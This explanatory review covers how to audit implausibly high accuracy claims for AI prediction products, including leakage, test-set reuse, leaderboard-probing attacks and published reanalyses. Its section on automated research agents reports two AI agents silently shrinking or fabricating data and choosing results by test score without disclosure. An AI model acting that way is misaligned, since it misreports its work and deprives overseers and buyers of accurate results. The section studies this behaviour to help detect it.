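# Auditing Implausibly High Accuracy Claims for Commercial AI Prediction Products

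## What an accuracy figure means and when it is too good

An AI prediction product uses data about a case to guess something its user does not yet know, such as whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a customer will leave, a share price will rise, or a machine wrote a student's essay. Vendors usually advertise these products with a number, such as "95% accurate". Auditing the number means finding out what someone counted, on which cases, and whether the product would do as well on the buyer's own cases. Sometimes it does far worse. When outside researchers tested a sepsis model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, it performed well below the company's own figures.

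Developers build most of these products with machine learning. They start with past cases that have recorded outcomes, called labels. A program adjusts a model's internal settings until the model's predictions fit the labels in one set of cases, the training data. A model can fit those cases by memorising them, so developers score it on a separate set, the holdout.

An advertised accuracy figure is normally a score on held-out test cases, and buyers read it as a forecast of how the product will do on new cases. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out three conditions under which that reading is safe. The test cases must be independent of the model, drawn at random from the single population the claim is about, and numerous enough that chance has little effect on the score. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, but most problems with vendors'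 figures come from violating one of the three.

### What the measures count

"Accuracy" in an advertisement can refer to several quantities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 measures using one real model, ADNEX, which is used before surgery to estimate the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. With the threshold set at a probability of 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had cancer. Of the 316 it did not flag, 20 had cancer.

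| Measure | What it gives | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the model classifies correctly | 79% |
| Sensitivity | Share of real positives it flags | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of real negatives it leaves unflagged | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of its alerts that are correct | 72% |
| AUROC | Chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1.0 is perfect) | 0.91 |
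| Calibration | Whether its probabilities match what happens | 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied |

All of these are genuine results for one model on one group of patients. A brochure could print 95% or 64%, and a buyer who does not know which measure it used cannot compare the figure with anything. AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks cases, though it is easy to mistake for a percentage of correct answers. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, even though a doctor following the model would then advise against extensive surgery for women at extremely high risk.

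### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs. If 7% of a hospital's patients develop some complication, a product that always answers "no" is 93% accurate but identifies none of those patients.

Another product might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 1,000 patients, 70 will have the complication and 930 will not. The product correctly flags 63 of the 70 and wrongly flags 10% of the 930, which is 93 people. Of its 156 alerts, 63 are right, so its positive predictive value is 40%. Its overall accuracy is 90%, three points below that of the product that always answers "no", even though it is more useful.

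Vendors often test on sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and there the same product looks much better. With 500 of each it gives 450 true alerts and 50 false ones, and 90% of its alerts are right. Nothing about the product has changed. The general relation is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

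At a base rate of 1%, a product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity produces 9 true alerts and 99 false ones per 1,000 cases, so about one alert in twelve is correct.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on real data. It reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. The base rate was 15%. The best model built on the national population registers correctly identified 64% of the people who had a child and 91% of those who did not, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Those figures imply an overall accuracy of roughly 87%, which would look respectable in an advertisement but is only about two percentage points higher than the 85% achieved by answering "no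 child" for everyone.

### How a figure comes out too high

Leakage occurs when a model is developed or tested with information it would not have when making a real prediction. A sepsis model that takes antibiotic orders as an input, for example, can score well because doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) formally defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how the data were collected, sampled or prepared. Leakage can be subtle. The organisers of the Dutch contest put each household entirely in either the training data or the holdout, since a new baby is usually an outcome for two people. They still found one possible leak afterwards, in the way the Dutch statistics office identifies couples who live together without registering.

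Temporal contamination, which finance researchers call look-ahead bias, is the leakage of information from after the prediction date. An example is a language model that "predicts" last year's share prices after training on news articles that report them.

Reusing a test set can inflate accuracy even when no inputs are leaked. If a vendor trains 200 versions of a model, scores them all on the same 500 cases and advertises the best score, part of that score is luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, faced this risk because they trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They chose the best model on one part of the data and scored it on another, then rotated the parts. They have also set aside half of the families so that they can run the finished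 procedure on them once at the end. Few vendors describe similar safeguards. The harm from skipping them ranges from negligible to severe, depending on how many versions are compared and how small the test set is.

A figure can also fall on retesting when nobody has made these mistakes, most often because the population is different. In the Dutch contest, the best model built on survey data scored 0.76 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and shifts with the base rate. The survey sample had a base rate of 22%. The score dropped to 0.68 when the organisers lowered the base rate in the training data to the general population's 15%, and to 0.63 when they did the same in the holdout. Accuracy can also fall over time. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested on a single cohort measured at the same time. They warn that their estimates may be optimistic for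 real use, because a deployed model has to predict a later period, when the old patterns may no longer hold.

A different definition of the outcome is harder to spot. One firm might count a customer as lost when they close their account, while another does so after 90 days without a purchase. A sepsis model may have been trained on cases identified by billing codes, while the hospital judges it by clinical criteria. Other accuracy figures are misstatements with no adequate test behind them. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged this about the 98% accuracy claimed by Workado, which sold software for detecting machine-written text.

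An auditor has to distinguish a leak from a difference in population because a leak makes the accuracy figure wrong for every buyer, while a difference in population may make it wrong only for this one. In the second case, the figure can still be correct for the hospital where the vendor measured it.

### Judging whether a figure is plausible

Outsiders rarely see the training data, at least at first, but they can make a few comparisons using little more than the claim and some knowledge of the task.

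The easiest comparison is with a simple baseline, meaning the score a trivial method gets on the same cases. The method could be always answering "no" or, often much stronger, predicting that things will stay as they are. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, gives the example of the h-index, a running measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has. Models seemed to forecast it very well, but mostly because the index accumulates, so someone with an index of 30 today will have at least 30 in five years.

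A vendor can make a product look much more impressive by choosing a weak baseline. In the Dutch contest, the best survey model scored three times as high as a baseline of basic demographic facts (0.76 against 0.25). It scored only 19% higher than a baseline that used people's own statements about whether and when they wanted children (0.76 against 0.64), and most of the submitted models failed to beat that second baseline. So a high score that a one-question survey nearly matches is believable but not worth much money. A score far above every sensible baseline deserves a closer look to find out where the extra information comes from.

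Independent results on the same task are a stronger guide where they exist. Sivak and colleagues found that very different methods, including a fine-tuned large language model, scored within a few hundredths of one another on the register data, and the top five models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. If a company then announced near-perfect predictions from the same registers, the most likely explanations would be a fault or a new source of information. New information is a real possibility, since the survey model did at least as well as the register model with a tiny fraction of the data, largely because the survey asked people what they intended. The survey holdout had only 395 people, and the 95% confidence interval around the score of 0.76 ran from 0.68 to 0.83, so two products with the same true performance could get quite different scores on a test of that size.

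Errors in the test labels limit the accuracy a predictor can legitimately achieve. Suppose the outcome is yes or no, and a random share *e* of the labels is wrong. A predictor that always gives the true answer will disagree with every wrong label, so its measured accuracy will be 1 − *e*, or 95% if 5% of the labels are wrong.

A 98% score against labels with a 5% error rate therefore needs explaining. In a test of 1,000 cases, 50 labels would be wrong, and a 98% score allows at most 20 disagreements, so the product must have given the same wrong answer as the labels in at least 30 cases. It could have learned the labellers' habits, if their mistakes follow a pattern that also appears in the training data. It could also have seen the test labels, directly or through some input derived from them. Luck is a plausible explanation only when the test is small. With 100 cases, two or fewer labels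 will be wrong about 12% of the time, and a perfect predictor will then score 98% or more.

Label errors at about this rate are common. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets, based on human checks of labels flagged by an algorithm. Correcting the errors in two of the best-known sets did not change how the models ranked, so a test set with wrong labels can still rank products correctly even when their scores are inaccurate.

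### How predictable the outcome is at all

Even with perfect labels, some outcomes cannot be predicted with certainty from the information available beforehand. If 30% of patients with identical records develop a complication, the best possible guess for each of them is "no", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is this unavoidable error rate averaged over all cases. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* how to estimate it without building a model. Their method takes the smaller of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each case and averages the results. An error rate below the Bayes error may mean that developers have fitted their models to the test set.

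The probabilities are hard to get. For images, one can ask many people what a picture shows and use the split in their votes. This doesn't work for future events, such as whether a particular tenant will face eviction in six years. The best evidence on how predictable such events are usually comes from having many capable people try to predict them, and the most thorough attempt of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge.

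*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how the contest worked. The data came from a long-running US study that had followed families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), and whether the household had experienced eviction, material hardship, a caregiver's layoff or a caregiver's job training. Participants saw the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. Part of the other half was used to score entries on a public leaderboard during the contest. The organisers held back the rest, and nobody, including the organisers, knew how any entry scored on it until the end. This arrangement is close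 to ideal for preventing all three faults, though the organisers note that picking the best of many entries on one holdout still slightly overstates the winner's accuracy.

The contest drew valid entries from 160 teams. The organisers scored them by R², where 0 means no better than guessing the training average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables chosen by an expert in the field did only slightly worse than the winners and better than many entries. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

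For eviction, a headline accuracy figure could badly misrepresent such a result. According to a later reanalysis, *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*, 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting "no eviction" for every family would therefore be about 94% accurate, on a task where 160 teams could explain almost nothing.

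Why did they do so badly? Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose child's grades had come out far from the best model's prediction. They split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X the recorded facts and f(X) the model's prediction. The first term on the right is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records, and no algorithm can reduce it without new facts. The second term is the error in the model's estimate of the average outcome for each such group, which more cases can reduce. The interviews found many examples of the first. One girl's father died after the last round of data that the models could use. One boy with a predicted grade average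 of 3.15 reported 1.75 for a term in which he attended online school from the basement and played video games. The interviewers did not find a few missing questions that would have fixed the predictions.

Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the Challenge does not show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable. It had only about four thousand families for nearly thirteen thousand variables, adolescence is a volatile age, and other researchers have had more success predicting adults' hourly wages and school dropout. They think it does support expecting low accuracy from the kind of data usually available, especially for young and marginalised people. Cantrell and colleagues have since used the same study to test 484 outcomes instead of six. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average. The Dutch births contest simulated the chance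 involved in conception, pregnancy and contraceptive failure. This chance alone capped the F1 score for the register data somewhere between 0.88 and 0.96, depending on the assumptions, while the best real model scored 0.59.

Knowing what makes a prediction task easier or harder helps an auditor judge an accuracy claim. Lundberg and colleagues expect exceptions to low predictability where the time horizon is very short, such as a day, and where an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide to the later one. Many commercial products are closer to those exceptions than the Challenge was. A claim of 95% accuracy at predicting which machine will overheat in the next hour is not strange on its face, but the same claim about which nine-year-olds will struggle at age 15 would contradict nearly everything in this literature.

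Even then, a suspicious figure justifies an investigation but doesn't prove a flaw. Among the 484 outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues studied, one had an R² of 0.62, about twenty times the median and far above its one-variable baseline of 0.33. The outcome was the child's height at 15, and when they investigated, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine also scored 0.62. The comparison can also miss a real problem, since a leak that raises an AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75 produces a number that wouldn't look suspicious.

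## How much leakage and test-set reuse add to a score

In simple cases, textbook statistics give the size of the winner's curse, which is the amount luck adds to a score reported as the best of many. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% and its vendor tests it on 1,000 cases. The score will vary between random test sets, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points.

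If the vendor tests 100 versions of the model, all with a true accuracy of 80% and each making its mistakes independently of the others, their scores will form roughly a bell curve around 80%. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 1.26 percentage points, so the best version will score about 80 + 2.51 × 1.26 = 83.2%, but it will still be right 80% of the time on new cases.

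The same calculation gives these average gains, in percentage points, for other numbers of versions and test cases:

| Test cases | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Using ten times as many test cases cuts the gain by about two thirds, while training ten times as many versions raises it by only 30 to 60%. A vendor that trains 200 versions, scores them on 500 cases and reports the best score would gain about 4.9 points.

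The scores of real product versions are rarely independent, because the versions share training data and code and so tend to get the same cases wrong. If the correlation between the scores is ρ, the gain from picking the best version is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, the best of 100 versions on 1,000 cases gains 1.6 points instead of 3.2. The versions may also differ in true quality, in which case part of the winner's lead is real, and measuring how much requires testing on new cases.

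### What a developer can learn from scores alone

So far the vendor has built every version before looking at any score. Developers usually look at each score and then decide what to try next, which can add far more. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied an extreme case on public leaderboards like those of Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. Entrants there submit answers for a test set whose labels they cannot see, and the host returns a score each time. A short program in Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, exploits those scores as follows:

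1. Fill in several hundred answer sheets at random, submit them all and note the scores.
2. Keep every sheet that scores above 50%. On the others, flip every answer, so that a score of 49% becomes 51%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that the majority of these sheets give.

On a test of 1,000 yes/no items, a random sheet gets about 500 right, give or take 16. After the flipping, the average sheet gets about 513 right. That is a tiny advantage, but the vote adds it up. With 500 sheets, an average of 256.3 will have the right answer to any given item, with a standard deviation of 11.2, and a majority needs more than 250. The vote is therefore right on about 71% of the items, though nobody has looked at a single case. For *k* sheets and *n* items, the expected score is roughly

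Φ(√(2*k* ÷ π*n*)),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below the given value. Blum and Hardt's own version of the attack discards the losing sheets instead of flipping them, which lowers the result to about 65.5%. Simply reporting the best of 500 random sheets would give only about 55%.

None of this gain carries over to other cases. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the host held 12,000 labels and used 4,000 of them for the leaderboard. The winning submission did very well on those 4,000 but scored about 50% on the other 8,000. Kaggle's rounding of scores to five decimal places gave no protection, because the attack only needs scores accurate to within about 1/√*n*.

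This attack matters for sequestered test sets, where an independent party keeps the labels and the vendor submits predictions. A vendor that holds the labels for its own test set doesn't need it. If the tester returns an exact score for every submission, each score reveals a little about the labels. A developer can exploit this unintentionally, because keeping the changes that raised the score and averaging the resulting models is much the same procedure.

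The Ladder, a defence proposed by Blum and Hardt, releases a new score only if a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random sheets soon stop producing any feedback, because each success raises the score that the next one must beat. With ordinary scoring, the possible error grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so a hundred times as many submissions make it ten times larger. The Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the final rankings barely changed.

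*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that an entrant can defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission. It also calculates that guaranteeing an error of no more than one percentage point would take about a million test cases, though the method may do better in practice. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a stronger attack that uses only the submissions that made the released score jump. Hardt found another attack and proposed adding random noise to the scores. In his simulations, noise about three times as large as the score's sampling error removed most of the attack's benefit. By the arithmetic above, that much noise would cut the 71% to about 57%. On a 1,000-item test, however, it has a standard deviation of nearly five points, which would also hide most honest improvements.

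Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a more general method in 2015, the reusable holdout. It relies on differential privacy, a family of techniques that add measured noise to answers so that they reveal very little about any single record. This prevents analysts from tuning a model to individual test cases, so they can query the holdout a limited number of times with a known bound on the error. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, prefers a simpler rule that allows one assessment per holdout. The Fragile Families Challenge came close to this by keeping part of its data unscored until the contest ended.

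### Experiments that plant a leak

Theory gives the size of the luck but says little about leaks in the data themselves. To measure those, researchers run the same analysis twice, once properly and once with a deliberate mistake, and compare the two scores. Roth did this on 2,047 public datasets with yes/no outcomes. The median dataset had 1,901 rows and 18 input variables. Both versions used five-fold cross-validation, in which a program splits the data into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats until every part has served as the test. Roth sorts the mistakes into four classes:

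| Class | The mistake | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Preparatory steps, such as putting variables on a common scale, use the test cases' inputs | Below 0.005 |
| Selection | Test scores or test labels guide the choice of model, settings or encoding | 0.008 to 0.045 |
| Memorisation | Copies of test cases enter the training data | 0.001 to 0.073 |
| Boundary | A random split mixes periods or groups that real use would keep apart | 0.023 on average in 14 datasets with real dates; 0.01 in one grouped dataset |

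Textbooks warn most often about estimation leakage, but it mattered least. Combining three such mistakes lowered the score by 0.007. Selection inflated scores much more. Picking the best of ten model configurations by their test scores added 0.040, and the score rose in 92% of the datasets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds, the numbers that set a model's random choices, added 0.045.

Roth compared the best of ten configurations with one picked at random, so the 0.040 includes any real advantage the best configuration had. Roth estimates luck's share of the gain from the differences between seeds, assuming those are pure luck. On that assumption, luck makes up about 90% of the gain at around 1,900 rows but only 10% at 10,000 rows. The seed figure is uncertain because a second experiment put the gain from ten seeds at 0.016 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and at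 zero for logistic regression, a standard statistical model whose result does not depend on the seed.

Dataset size had a large effect on most of the mistakes. Roth drew samples of different sizes from the larger datasets and repeated four of the tests:

| Rows | Oversampling before the split | Choosing a model by test score | Best of ten seeds | Scaling on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.247 | 0.115 | 0.137 | 0.005 |
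| 200 | 0.177 | 0.068 | 0.084 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.079 | 0.048 | 0.056 | 0.001 |
| 2,000 | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | not reported | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

Oversampling duplicates cases of the rarer outcome to balance the data. If a developer oversamples before splitting the data, copies of the same case can end up in both the training and test sets. With 50 rows of data, this added 0.247 to the AUROC, about half the distance from guessing to perfect ranking. The 10,000-row figures at the bottom of the table come from a different group of datasets, so they are not strictly comparable with the others. Even so, a vendor with a few dozen patients can gain far more from this mistake than one with thousands.

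How much copied cases raise a score also depends on the model. Scores rose most for decision trees with no depth limit, which can fit every training case exactly, and much less for simple models such as logistic regression.

The evidence for the boundary result is limited. Random splitting raised the score in only 57% of the 14 datasets with real dates. For credit card fraud, it added 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows but just 0.013 in the full dataset. Roth also tested 92 currency datasets as a control, expecting no usable pattern over time, and found almost no difference. The average of 0.023 is therefore a poor guide to how much a product that forecasts a changing process might gain, and it does not cover language models trained on text about the events they predict.

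Roth's most useful finding for someone reading a brochure may be that the usual 95% confidence interval for a cross-validated score is too narrow. Vendors and researchers often report such intervals. Roth set half of each dataset aside, computed the interval on the other half and checked whether it contained the score on the half set aside. It did so only 55% of the time. The usual formula understates the uncertainty because it treats the five cross-validation scores as independent, although the five models share most of their training data. Coverage was no better with more data, at 56 or 57% in every size group.

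Part of the shortfall arises because the score on the half set aside also has sampling error. If the halves are equally noisy, even a perfect interval for the true performance would contain that score only about 83% of the time, but 55% is well below that. A wider interval, based on the full spread between the five scores, contained the score about 87% of the time.

Roth's corpus consists mainly of tidy public tables, with few medical records or business logs. Roth also develops software designed to prevent these mistakes and has not yet released the raw results. Independent evidence on the same questions is therefore valuable, and Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, provides some on a much smaller scale. Sharma used eight datasets, three types of model, five random splits and five kinds of leak, which makes 600 paired comparisons. The average changes in AUROC were:

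| Leak | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all data | +0.024 | 0.006 to 0.049 |
| Feature selection on all data | +0.019 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Copies of 20% of test cases in training | +0.015 | 0.004 to 0.028 |
| Scaling on all data | 0.000 | −0.001 to 0.000 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all data | −0.001 | −0.003 to 0.000 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the cases in it. If a developer computes those averages before splitting the data, each test case's own label goes into one of its inputs. Sharma tested this with a made-up category that had no connection to the outcome, so the whole gain in score came from leakage. Each label counts for more in the average when a category holds fewer cases. With logistic regression, the gain was 0.059 at about two cases per category and 0.006 at fifty. An auditor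 should therefore worry more about encoded postcodes or product codes with a few cases each than about a variable with three broad categories.

Feature selection means choosing which input variables to keep. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random numbers to each dataset, then kept up to 25 columns that best matched the labels. When the selection used all the labels, including those in the test set, some random columns survived because they happened to match the test labels too. Roth found almost no gain from this mistake in ordinary datasets, but an average gain of 0.018 in datasets with more than one variable for every ten cases, and up to 0.10 in some. Datasets like these are common in genetics, where a study may have thousands of measurements on a few hundred people.

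The two studies found similar effects for target encoding (0.021 in Roth's, 0.024 in Sharma's), and both found scaling harmless. In both, the most damaging mistakes gave the model access to test labels or whole test cases. Using only the test cases' inputs made little difference on data like these. Neither study shows that such steps are safe in general, and Sharma cites earlier work in which data preparation without labels biased the score.

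Averages also hide large differences between datasets. On a survey about extramarital affairs, target encoding raised the AUROC by 0.098, from 0.70 without the leak. On a dataset of wine measurements, it had almost no effect because the AUROC without the leak was already 0.997. A leak can add the most when the true score is mediocre, and vendors of products with mediocre scores also have the most to gain from it.

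*Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* (Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues, 2024) covers five kinds of leakage in brain-imaging models that make predictions from maps of the brain's connections. Some involve corrections for differences between scanning sites, and some involve members of the same family. Roth describes the work as the closest earlier comparison of several leaks on shared data. Small datasets made the leaks worse, as they did in most of Roth's tests. A buyer of a medical imaging product should therefore ask about relatives and scanning sites as well as repeated patients.

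### Automated research agents

Vendors increasingly use AI agents to build and test models, and an agent can try hundreds of versions without anyone watching. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to run research projects from idea to finished paper. The systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have been in the language models' training data.

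To detect whether the agents used the test labels, they flipped 20% or 30% of those labels at random without telling the agents. A model that doesn't use the test labels can't be expected to score above 80% or 70%, respectively, because label errors limit any predictor. An agent that consistently beat the limit must therefore have used them. Neither system consistently did. But both often cut down the dataset or made up new data without saying so in the final paper, and some of the accuracies above the limit came from these altered tests.

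The agents also used test scores to choose which results to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate results, ranked by their training and validation performance, then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else the same. After the reversal, Agent Laboratory picked the top-ranked candidate 43.5% of the time, down from 78.5%, and The AI Scientist v2 picked the lowest-ranked candidate nearly half the time. This happened because both systems passed the test scores to the component that chooses the winner. This form of test-set reuse is built into the software and occurs even if no model trains on a test case.

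Such choices are hard to see from outside. When the researchers asked a language model to find planted and natural faults of this kind, it was right 53.7% of the time with only the finished paper, compared with about 50% for guessing, and 81.5% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Both agents date from 2025 and the task was artificial, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems, but an agent given test scores as part of its goal can still select on them.

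### Whether reuse has inflated public benchmarks

If reuse is so easy to exploit, its effect should appear in scores on the best-known public benchmarks. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and thousands of researchers have spent years tuning image classifiers on it and comparing them on the same test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new images for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every classifier scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with the best falling from 82.9% to 72.2%.

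In the original paper, Recht and colleagues argue that test-set reuse is an "unlikely explanation" for this result, although Roth cites it as "evidence that years of repeated test-set reuse had inflated the original measurements". An auditor can apply the original paper's reasoning to any product with several versions.

They split the fall in accuracy into three parts: chance, tuning to the old test images, and a real difference between the old and new images. Chance cannot explain a fall of more than 10 points on 10,000 images, since the 95% margin of error is at most about one point. The newer and better classifiers fell slightly less than the older ones. If tuning were the main cause, they should have fallen further, because their developers had more years of test scores to learn from. Each extra point on the old images went with about 1.1 points on the new ones, and the ranking hardly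 changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had earlier found the same pattern on a smaller image benchmark.

Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. ImageNet's creators had paid online workers to select candidate photographs that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues made three new test sets from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labelled, and varied only how many workers had to agree on each image. Compared with the old test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one set and 3.2 on another, and rose by 2.1 on the set with the most agreement. A small change in how images were selected therefore moved average accuracy by about 14 points without any leakage.

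The 11.8-point fall occurred on the set whose level of agreement best matched the old images, so agreement alone does not explain why that set was harder. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse could have raised every classifier's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking and the trend intact. Ruling that out requires a second test set drawn at random from the same source as the first.

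Kaggle contest hosts usually split the test cases at random into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap was within two percentage points, and the public score was higher about as often as the private score. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had a split that was not random, and the others had either a public or private test set of 90 to 209 cases or cases from only seven people.

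Even among the top 10% of entries, whose makers had the most reason to fit the public cases, the gaps in the largest contests were only about one point. In several of these contests, a more sensitive statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but too little to matter for most purposes.

The best-of-*k* arithmetic makes this less surprising. The contest with the most submissions had 35,247, but its public test had about 249,000 cases. Even if every submission had been an independent attempt of equal quality, luck would have raised the top public score by less than half a point. In a speech recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public cases, the same calculation gives a gain of up to 3.6 points, yet the top entries did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones.

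Several things may have kept the gains below the theoretical limit. Contestants' models resemble one another, which lowers the gain from picking the best. Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who ignore small improvements are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Kaggle also limits how often contestants can submit. Because the private cases decide the prize, contestants lose if they fit the public cases too closely.

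A vendor may face the opposite incentive. If it advertises its best score on its own test and nobody keeps a private set, overfitting does it no harm until the product is in use. The Kaggle results show that heavy reuse can be harmless under good rules and with large tests, but they do not rule out overfitting by a vendor that has neither. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test that people will reuse, but note that a reliable recommendation needs broader study. Roth's results are consistent with this, since the gain from picking the best seed had almost disappeared by 5,000 rows.

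### What it takes to reach 99%

Most of the planted leaks above would raise an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.77 or 0.80. A gain of that size could win a sale over a more honest competitor, but it can't explain a vendor's claim of near-perfect performance. Several small leaks together also tend to add less than the sum of their separate gains, as happened in 92% of the datasets when Roth planted four at once.

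Copied test cases can do more, but only in bulk. Suppose a model is right on 70% of new cases and has memorised every test case that also appears in its training data. If a share *d* of the test cases are copies, its measured accuracy will be

*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.70.

Suppose a model gets 70% of new cases right, and gets every test case right if a copy of it was in the training data. If 20% of the test cases have such copies, the model scores 76%. To score 98%, it needs copies of about 93% of them. Duplication on that scale does happen, for example when a developer cuts each recording into hundreds of overlapping pieces and splits the pieces at random between training and test sets, so that nearly every test piece has a close match in training.

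A score can also be inflated by an input that contains the answer, or something recorded because of it. One such column can do this at any sample size. The experiments provide almost no evidence about this kind of leak, because Roth and Sharma both left it out. Sharma warns that leaks in real data, such as later information written back into old records, could have far larger effects than the leaks planted in the experiments.

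Research on diagnosing autism from brain scans suggests how much leakage can add to a score. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* puts the reported AUROC of recent scan-based models between 0.70 and 0.80. In a blind challenge, the best entries reached about 0.80 on hidden cases and 0.72 at a site added later. Studies that add questionnaire data report accuracies of 95 to 100%. Clinicians diagnose autism by observing behaviour, so a questionnaire about behaviour may already contain much of the information behind the diagnosis. A clinic could have good reasons to use such a questionnaire, but a vendor selling a brain-scan test could not fairly attribute the resulting accuracy to the scan.

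## Near-perfect results that failed reanalysis

Researchers in many fields have published near-perfect prediction scores. In some cases, others later obtained the data or code, found a fault and recomputed the score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects 22 reviews in which specialists looked for faults in their own field's use of machine learning. Every review reported leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers across 17 fields.

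Kapoor and Narayanan sort the leaks into eight types:

| Problem | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data mix | No separate test set | Scoring a model on the cases it learned from |
| | Preparing all the data together | Oversampling before the split |
| | Choosing inputs on all the data | Keeping the variables that best match the outcome, test cases included |
| | Duplicates | The same record in the training and test data |
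| The model has an input it should not have | Illegitimate inputs | Blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure |
| The test cases differ from those the claim is about | Temporal leakage | Testing on dates earlier than the training data |
| | Related cases | Images of one patient in both the training and test data |
| | Sampling bias | Leaving borderline cases out of an autism test |

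Sampling bias only loosely counts as data leakage, because it can occur without the model receiving any information it shouldn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also overstates performance, so their totals may count some papers that a narrower definition would exclude.

The website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has a running list of papers, which included 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. Of the 41 reviews on the list, 20 also give the number of papers examined. Across those 20 reviews, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) had a fault. The share ranges from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two other reviews. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 papers.

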